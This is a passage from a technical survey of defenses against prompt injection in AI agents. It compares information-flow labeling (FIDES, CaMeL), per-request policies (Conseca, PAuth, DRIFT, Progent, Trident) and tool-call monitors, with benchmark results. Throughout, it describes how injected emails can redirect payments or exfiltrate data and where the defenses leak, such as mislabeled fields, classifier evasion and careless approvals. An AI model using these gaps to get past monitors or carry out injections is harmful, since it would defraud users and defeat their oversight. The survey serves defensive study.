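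Meta's rule also had a gap, or at least an unclear definition. Meta originally marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even if it sees no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any sensitive system counts as the second property, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. By his definition, an assistant that can pay invoices has access to a sensitive system even if its inbox contains nothing private. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

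Both rules are deliberately coarse, which makes them easy to enforce. They treat an agent that has read one line of outside text the same as one that has read a thousand emails, and they apply to whole tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* uses the Rule of Two as a fixed upper limit. Once a session has one of the rule's properties, it keeps that property until the system discards the agent's context.

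### FIDES

Strict labels block some safe tasks. Suppose the office manager asks the assistant to send the company's outside accountant a summary of the last three emails. The request names the action and the recipient, so the emails don't need to influence either. But once the assistant reads them, it loses permission to send email outside the company and can't send the summary.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the agent's context:

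1. The agent calls the mailbox tool. Code around the tool labels each field of the result, such as the subject and the body.
2. If a field has a stricter label than the context, the system stores it in a hidden variable. The agent sees only the variable's name, and its context stays trusted.
3. The agent asks a separate language model to summarize the variable. This quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools. The system stores the summary in another untrusted variable.
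4. The agent proposes an email to the accountant with the second variable as its body.
5. The monitor checks the label of the call and of each input. The policy requires a trusted decision to send and a trusted recipient, but it accepts an untrusted body. The system inserts the summary and sends the email.

This assumes the company lets a trusted request override the confidentiality rule, since the accountant did not receive the original emails. Malicious text in one of those emails could still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, but could not redirect the message or add a payment.

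The agent can also open a hidden variable and read it, but its context then takes on the variable's label and the restrictions return.

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data never flows directly to a place the attacker can observe. An attacker may still learn something from which tools the agent calls, or when. Preventing this would require blocking nearly every visible action after the agent reads anything confidential. The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

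In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 20 against the tool filter. FIDES let 21 through with its policy checks off and none with them on. Hiding text therefore stopped most of the attacks, but the checks were needed to stop the rest.

Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so their labels could not miss an attack. The zero result therefore shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but not how often a company would get them right.

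The more informative result is how many tasks the agent could still complete when nobody attacked it:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic agent with the same kind of checks. It did worse on travel, where the policy allows many tools even in an untrusted context. Hiding text therefore helped little there, and GPT-4o sometimes mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time, the average advantage grew to 16 points. Better models won't remove all the losses, because many banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in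 it, which the policy forbids.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, fixes its plan before the agent reads anything. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains this with the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

When a user asks an agent to send a reminder to the address in their last email, a privileged model sees only that request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, asks a quarantined model for the address in it, and sends the reminder to that address. A special interpreter runs the program line by line. An attacker who wrote the email can't add a step, because the program was complete before the agent opened the email.

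The attacker can still supply a false address. Willison's 2023 design also kept the planning model away from untrusted text, but it had no defense against this. CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from, including that the address came from an email. Before the last step, it applies a policy, such as requiring the user's approval for messages to unknown addresses.

CaMeL therefore protects the sequence of steps by design, but its protection of the data depends on policies that somebody has to write and maintain. Users also have to read the approval prompts carefully. CaMeL's developers name both requirements as limitations and say that prompt injection is not fully solved. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticizes the choice of Python, because features such as exceptions make it hard to analyze a program in advance and to give strong guarantees about where its data goes.

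The developers wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes, that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. That is true of the attacks but not of the tasks. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reran both designs on the benchmark with newer models:

| | GPT-4.1: tasks completed without attack | GPT-4.1: attack success | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed without attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attack success |
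|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.5% | 34.1% | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, all approvals granted | 50.5% | 3.1% | 84.5% | 0.0% |

FIDES did worse here than in its developers' tests, which used different models and a different implementation. Both systems do even worse on data-dependent tasks like request C.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack in the test without any defense, so adding CaMeL stopped no additional attacks and cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The case for CaMeL and FIDES depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't include. A company may well accept losing that many tasks to protect a bank account, but it probably shouldn't do so to protect a calendar.

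### Label creep

Labels only become stricter as the agent works, so a long session can end with almost no useful tools. Researchers call this label creep.

When the assistant looks up Friday's meetings for request A, its context becomes untrusted because outsiders can send calendar invitations. This doesn't affect request A, which needs no other tool. But if the office manager then types "Now pay the florist the usual $60" in the same session, the monitor blocks the payment, even though no outsider influenced the request.

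Suppose each tool result has a one in five chance of containing outside text, independently of the others. The chance that the context is still trusted after $n$ results is $0.8^n$, or about 11% after ten results and 1% after twenty. Confidentiality labels also become more restrictive, because each new document can remove people from the list of permitted readers.

This problem affects agents more than ordinary programs. If a program makes a payment only when an email contains a bill, the email influences the choice of steps only until that branch ends. *SPA* (2026), which writes its plans as programs, labels steps this way. But an agent that decides what to do after every result has no such branches. As *Trident* points out, everything the agent has read can affect every later decision, so the restriction never ends.

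Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated systems of agents, varying the number, makeup and connections of the agents. Some arrangements lost less utility than others, but none prevented the loss entirely. They conclude that agents need a safe way to relax labels as well as better system design.

### Ways to relax the labels

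The simplest remedy is a new session for each request. The assistant could answer request A in one session and pay the florist in another, whose context contains no calendar entries. This discards useful context, and it can't help with request C, where the assistant has to read the email and act on it in the same task.

A new session is also clean only if nothing carries over from earlier sessions. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels at the end of a run. If the assistant saved a note based on the caterer's email, a later session could read the note with no record that an outsider influenced it. *MemLineage* stores the label with the note. *Trident* is stricter and treats anything an earlier agent task wrote as untrusted, which is safer but brings back some of the label creep.

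Meta's rule allows an agent to change its tools partway through a session. For example, an agent might browse the web with no access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens the company's files. It has to lose that ability before opening the files because an instruction from the web could still be in its context when it opens them.

Another remedy is to label smaller pieces. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares using one label for a whole session with labeling each item in the agent's memory. A single label never misses outside influence, but it makes interactive agents impractical. Labeling each item is far more usable, but the system has to work out which sources each item came from, and an attacker may write text that obscures those sources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how large each labeled piece should be as an unsolved problem.

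*Sightline* (2026) measures this trade-off. Its method estimates which inputs affected a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. With an agent based on Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of runs. It kept almost all the labels that tied attack calls to the injected text, and no attack call got past the integrity check. The result is encouraging, but the method replaces a guarantee with an error rate, and an attacker can test many emails until one exploits a miss.

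A person or a trusted program can also relax a label. Declassification allows more people to read a piece of data, and endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted. For example, the office manager might look at the caterer's bill and approve the payment. In the *Trident* tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, approvals raised the share of tasks completed under FIDES from 38.1% to 84.5%, close to the undefended agent's rate. But with GPT-4.1, attack success rose from 0.1% to 3.1% when the simulated user approved everything. It would have been 0.7% if the user had rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

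Costa and colleagues mention using a classifier that looks for injections instead of a person, but caution that this could weaken the guarantee. If a classifier can mark untrusted text as trusted, the system is only as reliable as the classifier, and an attacker can target it directly.

### Answers too short to carry an instruction

FIDES also lets the agent learn something from untrusted text without reading it. The agent asks the quarantined model a question and specifies the form of the answer, such as yes or no. Software forces the model to answer in that form. The answer remains untrusted, but its label also records its type, so the company can allow a payment after a yes-or-no answer and forbid one after free text.

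For request C, the assistant might ask whether the email contains a bill. If so, it can propose a payment to the account in the company's own supplier records, with the amount in a hidden variable. A forged email that produces a false "yes" still can't change the account. The company may pay its real caterer for a bill the caterer never sent, but it can usually recover the money. Costa and colleagues left these forced yes-or-no answers out of the agent they tested on AgentDojo, so their results don't show how well the method works.

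The agent gives up detail. If the email asks whether the oven in the office kitchen works, no prepared question will cover that. Asking more questions recovers some of the detail but gives the attacker more choices. An answer with $k$ possible values carries $\log_2 k$ bits, and $n$ bits of answers allow the attacker to choose among at most $2^n$ courses of action. *Trident* counts these bits and stops the agent at a fixed budget. In its tests on data-dependent tasks, a typical run without a budget used 19 to 26 bits. Even 19 bits allow more than 500,000 courses of action, so a budget that large gives little assurance that none of them is harmful. One bit is enough for an attacker if one of the two permitted actions is dangerous. Short answers therefore need to be combined with tight limits on what the agent may do after each one.

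### Labels compared with judges that read the text

The main advantage of labels is that an attacker can't get past them by rewording an attack, unless the system uses a model to assign or relax labels. The check in FIDES, for example, never looks at the wording of an email. With a classifier, the attacker can keep rewriting an attack until the classifier fails to recognize it. Willison describes a study in which 14 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses that relied on prompting, training, filters or secret knowledge. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the defenses, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each one, the rate was above 90% for most of them.

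Labels also depend on a question of fact, whether an outsider could have written the input, rather than on an estimate of the probability $p$ that a request is hostile. That probability was the hardest number to obtain for the risk rule.

It can be hard to tell who could have written an input. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but showed the amounts, which it had labeled as trusted. The agent saw a large amount and changed the password without reading the description. The policy allowed this, even though anyone who sends money to an account chooses the amount. *Trident* gives a subtler example. A mail server can verify the sender's address, but if the agent searches for emails that mention "invoice", an attacker can influence which email comes up, so the choice of address is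 untrustworthy even though the address is genuine.

Confidentiality labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. The label is then too strict and blocks legitimate work, whereas failing to label untrusted data as untrusted makes an attack possible.

All these designs trust the user, and for some requests this matters more than any labeling error. If a trainee who has no right to make payments types "Pay this bill", the request gets the highest trust label and the context contains no outside text. A request from the office manager gets the same label even if it includes a paragraph pasted from an email that the manager doesn't know is forged. FIDES and CaMeL would treat both requests as what the user really wants. The trainee's role ceiling stops the first payment, but the office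 manager is allowed to make payments, so the account and the amount still have to be checked.

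## Writing a separate policy for each request

A grant that only lists tools doesn't limit their inputs, such as the account and the amount for the payment tool. Some judges therefore write a policy for each request, a set of rules that can limit the inputs (or arguments) of individual tool calls, the order of the calls and how many the agent may make.

Request B ("Tell Jane I will be 15 minutes late") needs only a short policy:

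1. Allow an email if its only recipient is Jane's address in the company directory and it has no attachment.
2. Allow one such email.
3. Block every other call.

The grant {send internal email} would let the assistant email any colleague any number of times. If the assistant has to find Jane's address itself, another rule can allow a directory lookup and require the lookup to come before the email.

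Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that a policy $P$ allows, and $L(P)$ the set of sequences of calls that it allows. Rules 1 and 3 define $A(P)$, which contains every possible email to Jane. An agent that followed only these rules could send her 500 emails. Rule 2 limits $L(P)$ to sequences of at most one email.

Nobody can write a complete policy for request C ("Deal with what the caterer's email asks for") before reading the email. A rule can allow the assistant to open it, but a payment rule needs a payee and an amount, and an email rule needs a recipient, none of which is known yet. The number of actions is also unknown. *Trident* argues that if a request only specifies where the agent should look, no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker wants. A request that also mentions an event or an account gives the judge more information.

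### Conseca: rules from trusted information

One way to keep attackers from influencing the policy is to write it without any text they could have supplied. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) do this in *Contextual Agent Security* with Google's prototype, Conseca. A language model receives the request, the tool documentation, some example policies and any context that the developer trusts, such as the date, file names and known email addresses. For each tool, the model decides whether the agent may use it, writes patterns that the arguments must match, and explains the rule in plain English so that people can audit it. Ordinary code then checks every call. If the code blocks a call, the agent receives the explanation and can try something else.

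In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy allows emails only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting anything.

The model can write tighter rules when it has more trusted context. If the context includes the address of Alice's team, the policy can allow that address instead of every address at the company. But outsiders can sometimes choose an email address or a file name, so each added item may give them a way to influence the policy. Conseca and the other systems in this section trust the request itself, including any text the user pasted into it, as FIDES and CaMeL do.

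Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks with files and email. The agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that blocked only deletion. It completed none with a fixed policy that blocked every change. The security evidence is thinner because it comes from a single planted email, designed to get the agent to forward confidential messages. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

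That exception closely resembles request C. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca can't predict which actions such a request will need. Conseca also checks each call separately, so it can't stop an agent from flooding someone's inbox with emails that are individually acceptable.

### PAuth: deriving the exact call

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to derive the exact call a request implies. OAuth scopes, the permissions MiniScope chooses among, can let an agent make transfers but can't limit it to the one the user asked for. More detailed permissions don't fully solve this because the correct amount may not be known yet, as when a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

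Their system, PAuth, handles this request in four steps:

1. The user signs the text of the request, and both banks receive it.
2. At Chase, a language model that sees no outside content translates the request into a short program. Ordinary code keeps only the parts that determine the transfer. The payee must be Citi, the amount must be a quarter of the balance, and the balance must exceed $1,000.
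3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, with a signature that ties the number to that question.
4. Chase checks the signature, calculates that a quarter is $300, and accepts a transfer of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301 or a different payee, Chase asks the user.

An attacker who fully controls the agent still can't change the payment without the user's approval. However, a signature only proves which service supplied a value, not that the value is free of outside influence.

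Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks. PAuth referred all 634 calls to the user. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without an approval. After the researchers added missing details to the requests, all 100 did. For example, one request told the agent to invite a new colleague whose details were in a message. The rewritten request gave her name, email address and the channels to add her to.

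Someone has to read the message to make that change. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent look up the missing values, add them to the request and highlight them for the user to confirm. This could combine several approvals into one, but the user still has to notice any value that an attacker supplied. For request C, the office manager would have to confirm nearly everything that matters.

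The translation costs between $0.002 and $0.038 per task. A bigger obstacle may be that each participating service needs a language model, or a trusted proxy in front of it, and must see the text of the user's request.

### DRIFT: a plan that allows exceptions

A policy fixed in advance can also block legitimate work when the original plan is incomplete. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *DRIFT*. Before the agent reads anything, a language model writes the shortest sequence of calls that should complete the task, with a checklist of arguments for each call. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist prevents the agent from using the same tool to book one from London to New York.

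DRIFT allows tool calls that depart from the plan if they only read data. If such a call would change data or contact a third party, a language model decides whether it fits the user's intention. DRIFT adds approved calls to the plan and refers the others to the user. In the tests, a referral counted as a refusal. Before tool results enter the agent's memory, another component removes any instructions in them that conflict with the user's request.

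Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent running GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

| Parts in use | Tasks completed without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| + check on departures | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| + removal of conflicting instructions | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Removal of conflicting instructions only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

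With the fixed plan, the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. Its success rate dropped sharply on tasks that required three or more tool calls. Checking departures from the plan recovered three quarters of the loss but more than doubled the success rate of attacks. Removing conflicting instructions worked surprisingly well by itself, so the plan accounts for only part of the final result.

DRIFT has no fixed limit on what the checking model can approve. For request C, almost anything in the caterer's email could seem to fit the user's intention. The attacks that got past AgenTRIM showed that allowing all reads is also risky. CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn. DRIFT balanced security and usefulness better than the other defenses on those tasks, but Li and colleagues say all of the defenses performed poorly.

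### Progent: updates from tool results

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a language model rewrite the policy as the agent works, but treat new permissions differently from new restrictions. Their example is close to request C. A user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week":

1. The first policy allows only a search for an email with that sender and subject.
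2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The model proposes rules for three more tools. These are new permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model limits Slack messages to that name, and this restriction takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injection that tries to get the inbox sent to an outsider. Even if it fools the model, a rule allowing external email would be a new permission and would need approval.

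A language model doesn't decide whether an update adds permissions. If $P$ is the current policy and $P'$ the proposed one, the system applies the update automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, searches for a call that the updated policy $P'$ allows and the current policy $P$ blocks. If there is none, the update adds no permissions. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, whatever the tool results contain. This guarantee depends on the approver, who must distinguish genuine new needs from injected ones when both arise from text the agent has read.

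With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. With updates, the rate fell to 1.0%, even though the system approved every new permission. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every new permission.

Only 6% of updates needed approval in these tests, but this figure probably reflects AgentDojo more than Progent. Only 20 of the benchmark's 97 tasks are data-dependent, according to a count by Costa and colleagues cited in *Trident*. AgentDyn's count of 6 tasks used a narrower definition. The benchmark therefore makes designs that fix permissions in advance look better than they would on requests like C, and it tests Progent's approval step very little.

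The four systems compare as follows:

| | What the rule-writing model reads | What the rules limit | What happens with request C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | Request and trusted context | Arguments of each call | The model has to guess which actions to allow |
| PAuth | Request | The exact call, including calculated values | The user confirms the details |
| DRIFT | Request | Order and arguments | A model judges each important departure |
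| Progent | Request, then tool results | Arguments of each call | An approver rules on new permissions |

### Trident: rules with blanks

Conseca's model gets too little information to write a policy for request C, while Progent's model reads text that an attacker may have written. *Trident*, from November 2026, describes a way to avoid both problems. A model chooses the form of each rule before the agent reads the email, and ordinary code later fills in the details from records that outsiders can't edit.

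Trident divides the work among three language models:

| Model | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model | Request, company rules and tool descriptions | The policies for the task |
| Planning model | Request, tool descriptions, trusted data and short answers about untrusted data | The next tool call or question |
| Data model | Untrusted text, with the request and one question | An answer in a fixed form |

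The policy model never receives output from the other two. The data model has no tools. A reference monitor checks the output of all three.

The main example in *Trident* is a more detailed version of request C. Jane, who is the user's manager in this version, has forwarded an email from the caterer about last week's offsite meeting. The user asks the agent to handle the request in the email, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done.

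Trident uses several layers of rules. An administrator writes the root policy in advance for all tasks. In the example, it allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file, and email to colleagues and vendor contacts. For each task, the policy model writes a narrower "task ceiling", which here allows one payment and emails to Jane and one vendor contact. It also writes an initial policy for what the agent may do immediately. Only the root policy is a ceiling in the sense of $C$, because no judgment about a request can exceed it. The task ceiling is a judgment, and the user can approve exceptions to it.

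A template is a rule with a blank in it. The payment template allows one payment of up to $5,000 to an account, provided that the account comes from a vendor record. The administrator writes the templates, and the policy model can select them or make them stricter. The task then proceeds in six steps:

1. The policy model writes the task ceiling and the initial policy, and selects the templates. A solver checks that the initial policy and every possible version of each template fit within the task ceiling, and that the task ceiling fits within the root policy.
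2. The agent opens Jane's email. The planning model receives only a label for the text.
3. The planning model sends the data model a form. It asks whether the email contains an invoice and which of the three vendors sent it. It also asks for the amount and a draft reply, which the planning model can use but can't read.
4. The agent looks up that vendor's record. The monitor copies the account number into the payment template, and the rule takes effect.
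5. The agent pays the invoice, which uses up the rule.
6. The agent replies to the caterer and tells Jane.

If an injection replaces the caterer's account number, the payment violates the root policy and the monitor blocks it without asking the user. A genuine second charge from the caterer would exceed the task ceiling without violating the root policy, so the user could approve it once.

The amount is less well protected because it appears only in the email. An attacker could raise it to $5,000, but the money would still go to one of the company's own vendors.

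If a call exceeds the task ceiling but all of its arguments are trusted, the monitor approves it on the user's behalf, so the root policy is the effective limit on such calls.

### The limit on what an attacker can change

Trident limits the bits that reach the planning model with two budgets. The influence budget $\beta$ covers the answers that the planning model sees. The feedback budget $\sigma$ covers messages about whether a call or question succeeded, when the outcome could depend on hidden data. In the example, the invoice question uses one bit and the choice of vendor uses $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

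The main theorem concerns the "observable trace" of a run, which includes the planning model's proposals, the replies it receives and the calls that the monitor carries out. Suppose that the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and all random choices stay fixed, and only the attacker's text changes. The attacker can then select among at most

$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

observable traces.

The proof counts branches. Suppose $r$ bits remain and the next reply has $d$ possible values. The monitor charges $c$ bits, where $c \ge \log_2 d$, so there are at most $2^c$ branches. Each branch has $r - c$ bits left. If it can lead to at most $2^{r-c}$ traces, then the total is at most

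$$2^c \times 2^{r-c} = 2^r$$

At the start of the task, $r = \beta + \sigma$.

With $\beta = 3$ and $\sigma = 2$, the limit is 32. A run that sends the invoice form once and then proposes a payment has only ten possible outcomes. The form can fail (one outcome), find no invoice and name one of three vendors (three outcomes), or find an invoice from one of three vendors, after which the payment succeeds or fails (six outcomes). If both budgets are zero, the attacker can't change the trace.

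The theorem doesn't assume that any of the models behaves well, but it does assume that:

- Each model sees only its intended inputs, and every tool call goes through the monitor.
- Tools accurately report which data they read and change.
- The system correctly tracks which stored data an outsider could have influenced.
- The root policy stays fixed, the solver is correct, and nobody tampers with the user or the approval screen.
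- Calls run one at a time, and every call that the monitor allows succeeds.

The researchers used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the proof for a mathematical model of the monitor. They used a separate tool to verify only selected parts of the monitor's Python code. Neither check tests whether an administrator wrote a sensible root policy.

The theorem limits the number of traces, not the harm one trace can do. It also doesn't cover the contents of hidden values, so two runs that send completely different emails to the same person can have the same observable trace.

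The limit is also very loose at practical budgets, because a typical run used 19 to 26 bits. In the main tests, the researchers set the budgets so high that the agent never reached them. The protection they measured therefore came from the policies, the user's approvals and hiding the text.

A second theorem, probably more useful in practice, is that every call the monitor carries out satisfies the root policy, including calls the user approves. A careless user can approve an unnecessary payment to a vendor on file, but not a payment to a stranger.

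### A benchmark of data-dependent tasks

Because AgentDojo contains so few data-dependent tasks, Trident's developers built a new benchmark called ReplanInject. It has 45 tasks involving banking, office work, Slack and travel:

- In 2 tasks, the request names every action.
- In 22, it names the action, but the content settles a condition or a choice.
- In 18, the content decides which actions to take and how many.
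- In 3, the request says only where to look.

Every task requires the agent to read the text that contains the injection, so a defense can't do well by avoiding untrusted content. Each task has two attacker goals and four styles of injection, which makes 360 attacked runs. The researchers repeated each run three times.

They measured attack success under "careless approval", where the user grants every request, and "careful approval", where the user rejects any request that shows the attacker's action. Real users probably fall somewhere in between.

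| | GPT-4.1: utility under attack | GPT-4.1: attack success, careless / careful | Claude Sonnet 4.5: utility under attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attack success, careless / careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 20.2% | 68.1% (no approvals) | 58.9% | 12.9% (no approvals) |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% (no approvals) | 8.8% | 0.0% (no approvals) |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% (no approvals) | 3.3% | 0.0% (no approvals) |
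| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% / 0.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% / 0.0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% / 11.9% | 55.7% | 7.0% / 5.8% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% / 0.0% | 64.4% | 3.4% / 0.0% |

With two other models, Trident completed 55.2% (gpt-oss-120b) and 74.2% (Gemma 4 31B) of attacked tasks, so its range across all four models was 54% to 74%. No attacks succeeded with careful approval, and at most 4.8% of attacks succeeded with careless approval. Progent did worse partly because injected text could widen its policy.

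CaMeL and FIDES without approvals stopped nearly every attack but were almost useless for these tasks. CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance, completed only 116 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, a total that includes runs with no attack. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call unrelated to the attacker because the call depended on untrusted data.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of attacked tasks, compared with 64.4% for Trident. Its advantage came from the 18 tasks in which the content determines the actions, where FIDES asked the user for approval about twice per run. On the other 27 tasks, the two systems were nearly equal. When the user could approve only one request per run, Trident completed slightly more tasks than FIDES, 57.3% compared with 54.7%.

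FIDES also relies more on the user's approval than Trident does. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the planning model in FIDES read text derived from untrusted data in 90% of runs, and after that the user's review was the only check on a blocked call. In Trident, an approved call still has to satisfy the root policy. A company with attentive users might reasonably prefer FIDES because it completes more tasks, while a company that expects its users to approve almost everything has better reason to choose Trident.

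Trident's advantage was much smaller on AgentDojo, where most tasks are less open. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 82.4% of attacked tasks, compared with 85.1% for Progent and 86.8% with no defense, and no attack succeeded against any of the three. Across all four models, at most 0.1% of attacks on Trident succeeded, even with careless approval. On AgentDojo's 20 data-dependent tasks, Trident completed 52.7% to 64.4% of attacked runs, while CaMeL and FIDES without approvals completed 13.7% to 21.9%.

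A Trident run on ReplanInject cost $0.10 to $0.24, depending on the model, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. With GPT-4.1, Trident cost 3.8 times as much as Progent.

The comparison should be read with caution because the same researchers designed Trident, the benchmark and its attacks. They also avoided the newest models, because those resist the standard attacks too well to show what a defense adds. With a current model, an undefended agent would probably be safer than these figures suggest, so Trident would have fewer attacks to stop. The researchers did test stronger attacks designed for Trident. With GPT-4.1, the best of them succeeded in 10.0% of runs with careless approval and in none with careful approval.

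### How far this helps with request C

The office manager's actual request is harder than the main example in *Trident* because it mentions no event and no account. Trident could still handle a genuine bill if the caterer is on file and the policy model selects the payment template. It could also answer a question about the number of guests by replying to the caterer's usual address. If the caterer asked for something no template covers, the monitor would have to ask the office manager or refuse.

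On the most similar tasks, where the content decided which actions to take, Trident completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs, depending on the model. In the three tasks where the request said only where to look, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded when approval was careless. In these tasks, an attacker's instruction looks just like the instructions the user asked the agent to follow.

Better models could probably complete more of these tasks. Of the 48 failed runs the researchers examined, only one failed because the planning model needed text it wasn't allowed to read. In 27 runs, the planning model chose the wrong record, value or tool. In another 18, the data model gave a wrong answer or the planning model stopped too early.

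Better models won't remove the need for approvals, and approvals may be less reliable than the "careful" results suggest. Trident requested approval about once per attacked run on ReplanInject, but only 5.7% to 8.8% of those requests showed the attacker's action. The share would be far lower in an office where attacks are rare, which makes people more likely to approve requests out of habit.

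## Enforcing the grant and extending it during the task

A grant has no effect unless something outside the model blocks the calls the grant doesn't allow. Where those calls are blocked matters a lot. In the GitHub case, summarizing one repository's issues takes two read-only tools, but a broad token covers about 40 tools in every repository the user can access.

A company can enforce the grant in four places: the list of tools in the model's prompt, the reference monitor, the credential, and the data that tools return.

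### Leaving tools out of the prompt

The application can show the model only the two tools for reading issues. This works better than showing all 40 and telling the model which ones to avoid, as Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, found with 200 tasks in which the most relevant tool was one the agent had no right to use. The models chose a forbidden tool in these shares of tasks:

| | All tools visible | All visible, with a list of permitted ones | Forbidden tools hidden |
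|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the models could only choose from the tools they saw. The other figures probably overstate the problem, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool every time. In a separate test where the models could decline and the permitted tools could not satisfy the request, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases, even with the forbidden tools visible.

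Hiding a tool does not block calls to it, because an injected instruction can supply the tool's name and the agent may try to call it. Uppala's system therefore checks permissions again at every call. *Agentao* (2026), a framework for running agents, also treats visibility and authorization as separate decisions. The two visible tools can also be misused, since both accept a repository name and a misled agent can request the issues of a private repository.

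The list of permitted tools can change during the task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving the agent only the tool for its current step. If the agent has to calculate a total and then email it, the email tool stays unavailable during the calculation. An attacker can still influence the contents of the email the agent later sends.

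Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. According to MCP's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's tool list no longer varies between connections. The application that passes the list to the model must therefore do any tailoring for a particular request.

### Blocking the call

A reference monitor can check conditions that the prompt cannot enforce, such as whether the repository in a call is the one the user named. *ToolFence* sorts the inputs of each permitted tool into three kinds: those fixed before the agent starts, those that must come from a particular field of an earlier tool result, and those the agent may choose freely because no authority depends on them. For a payment, the account might have to come from the supplier record, while the agent writes the reference line itself. The monitor uses its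 own reviewed list of tools and inputs, because third parties may have written the descriptions that the model sees.

A misled agent can still make harmful calls that fit the rules, or calls whose effects aren't visible in the text of the call. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a project's standard command for deleting old build files. In one project the command deletes only those files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because a file in the project determines what the command does. A monitor that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

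Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container without network access. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted, and a language model compares these effects with the user's task. If the model judges that they don't fit the task, the system restores the container to its earlier state. In tests where a tool contained hidden harmful behavior, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of the same tasks. But this method works only for actions that the system can undo, so an office assistant can't use it to try out a payment or an external email.

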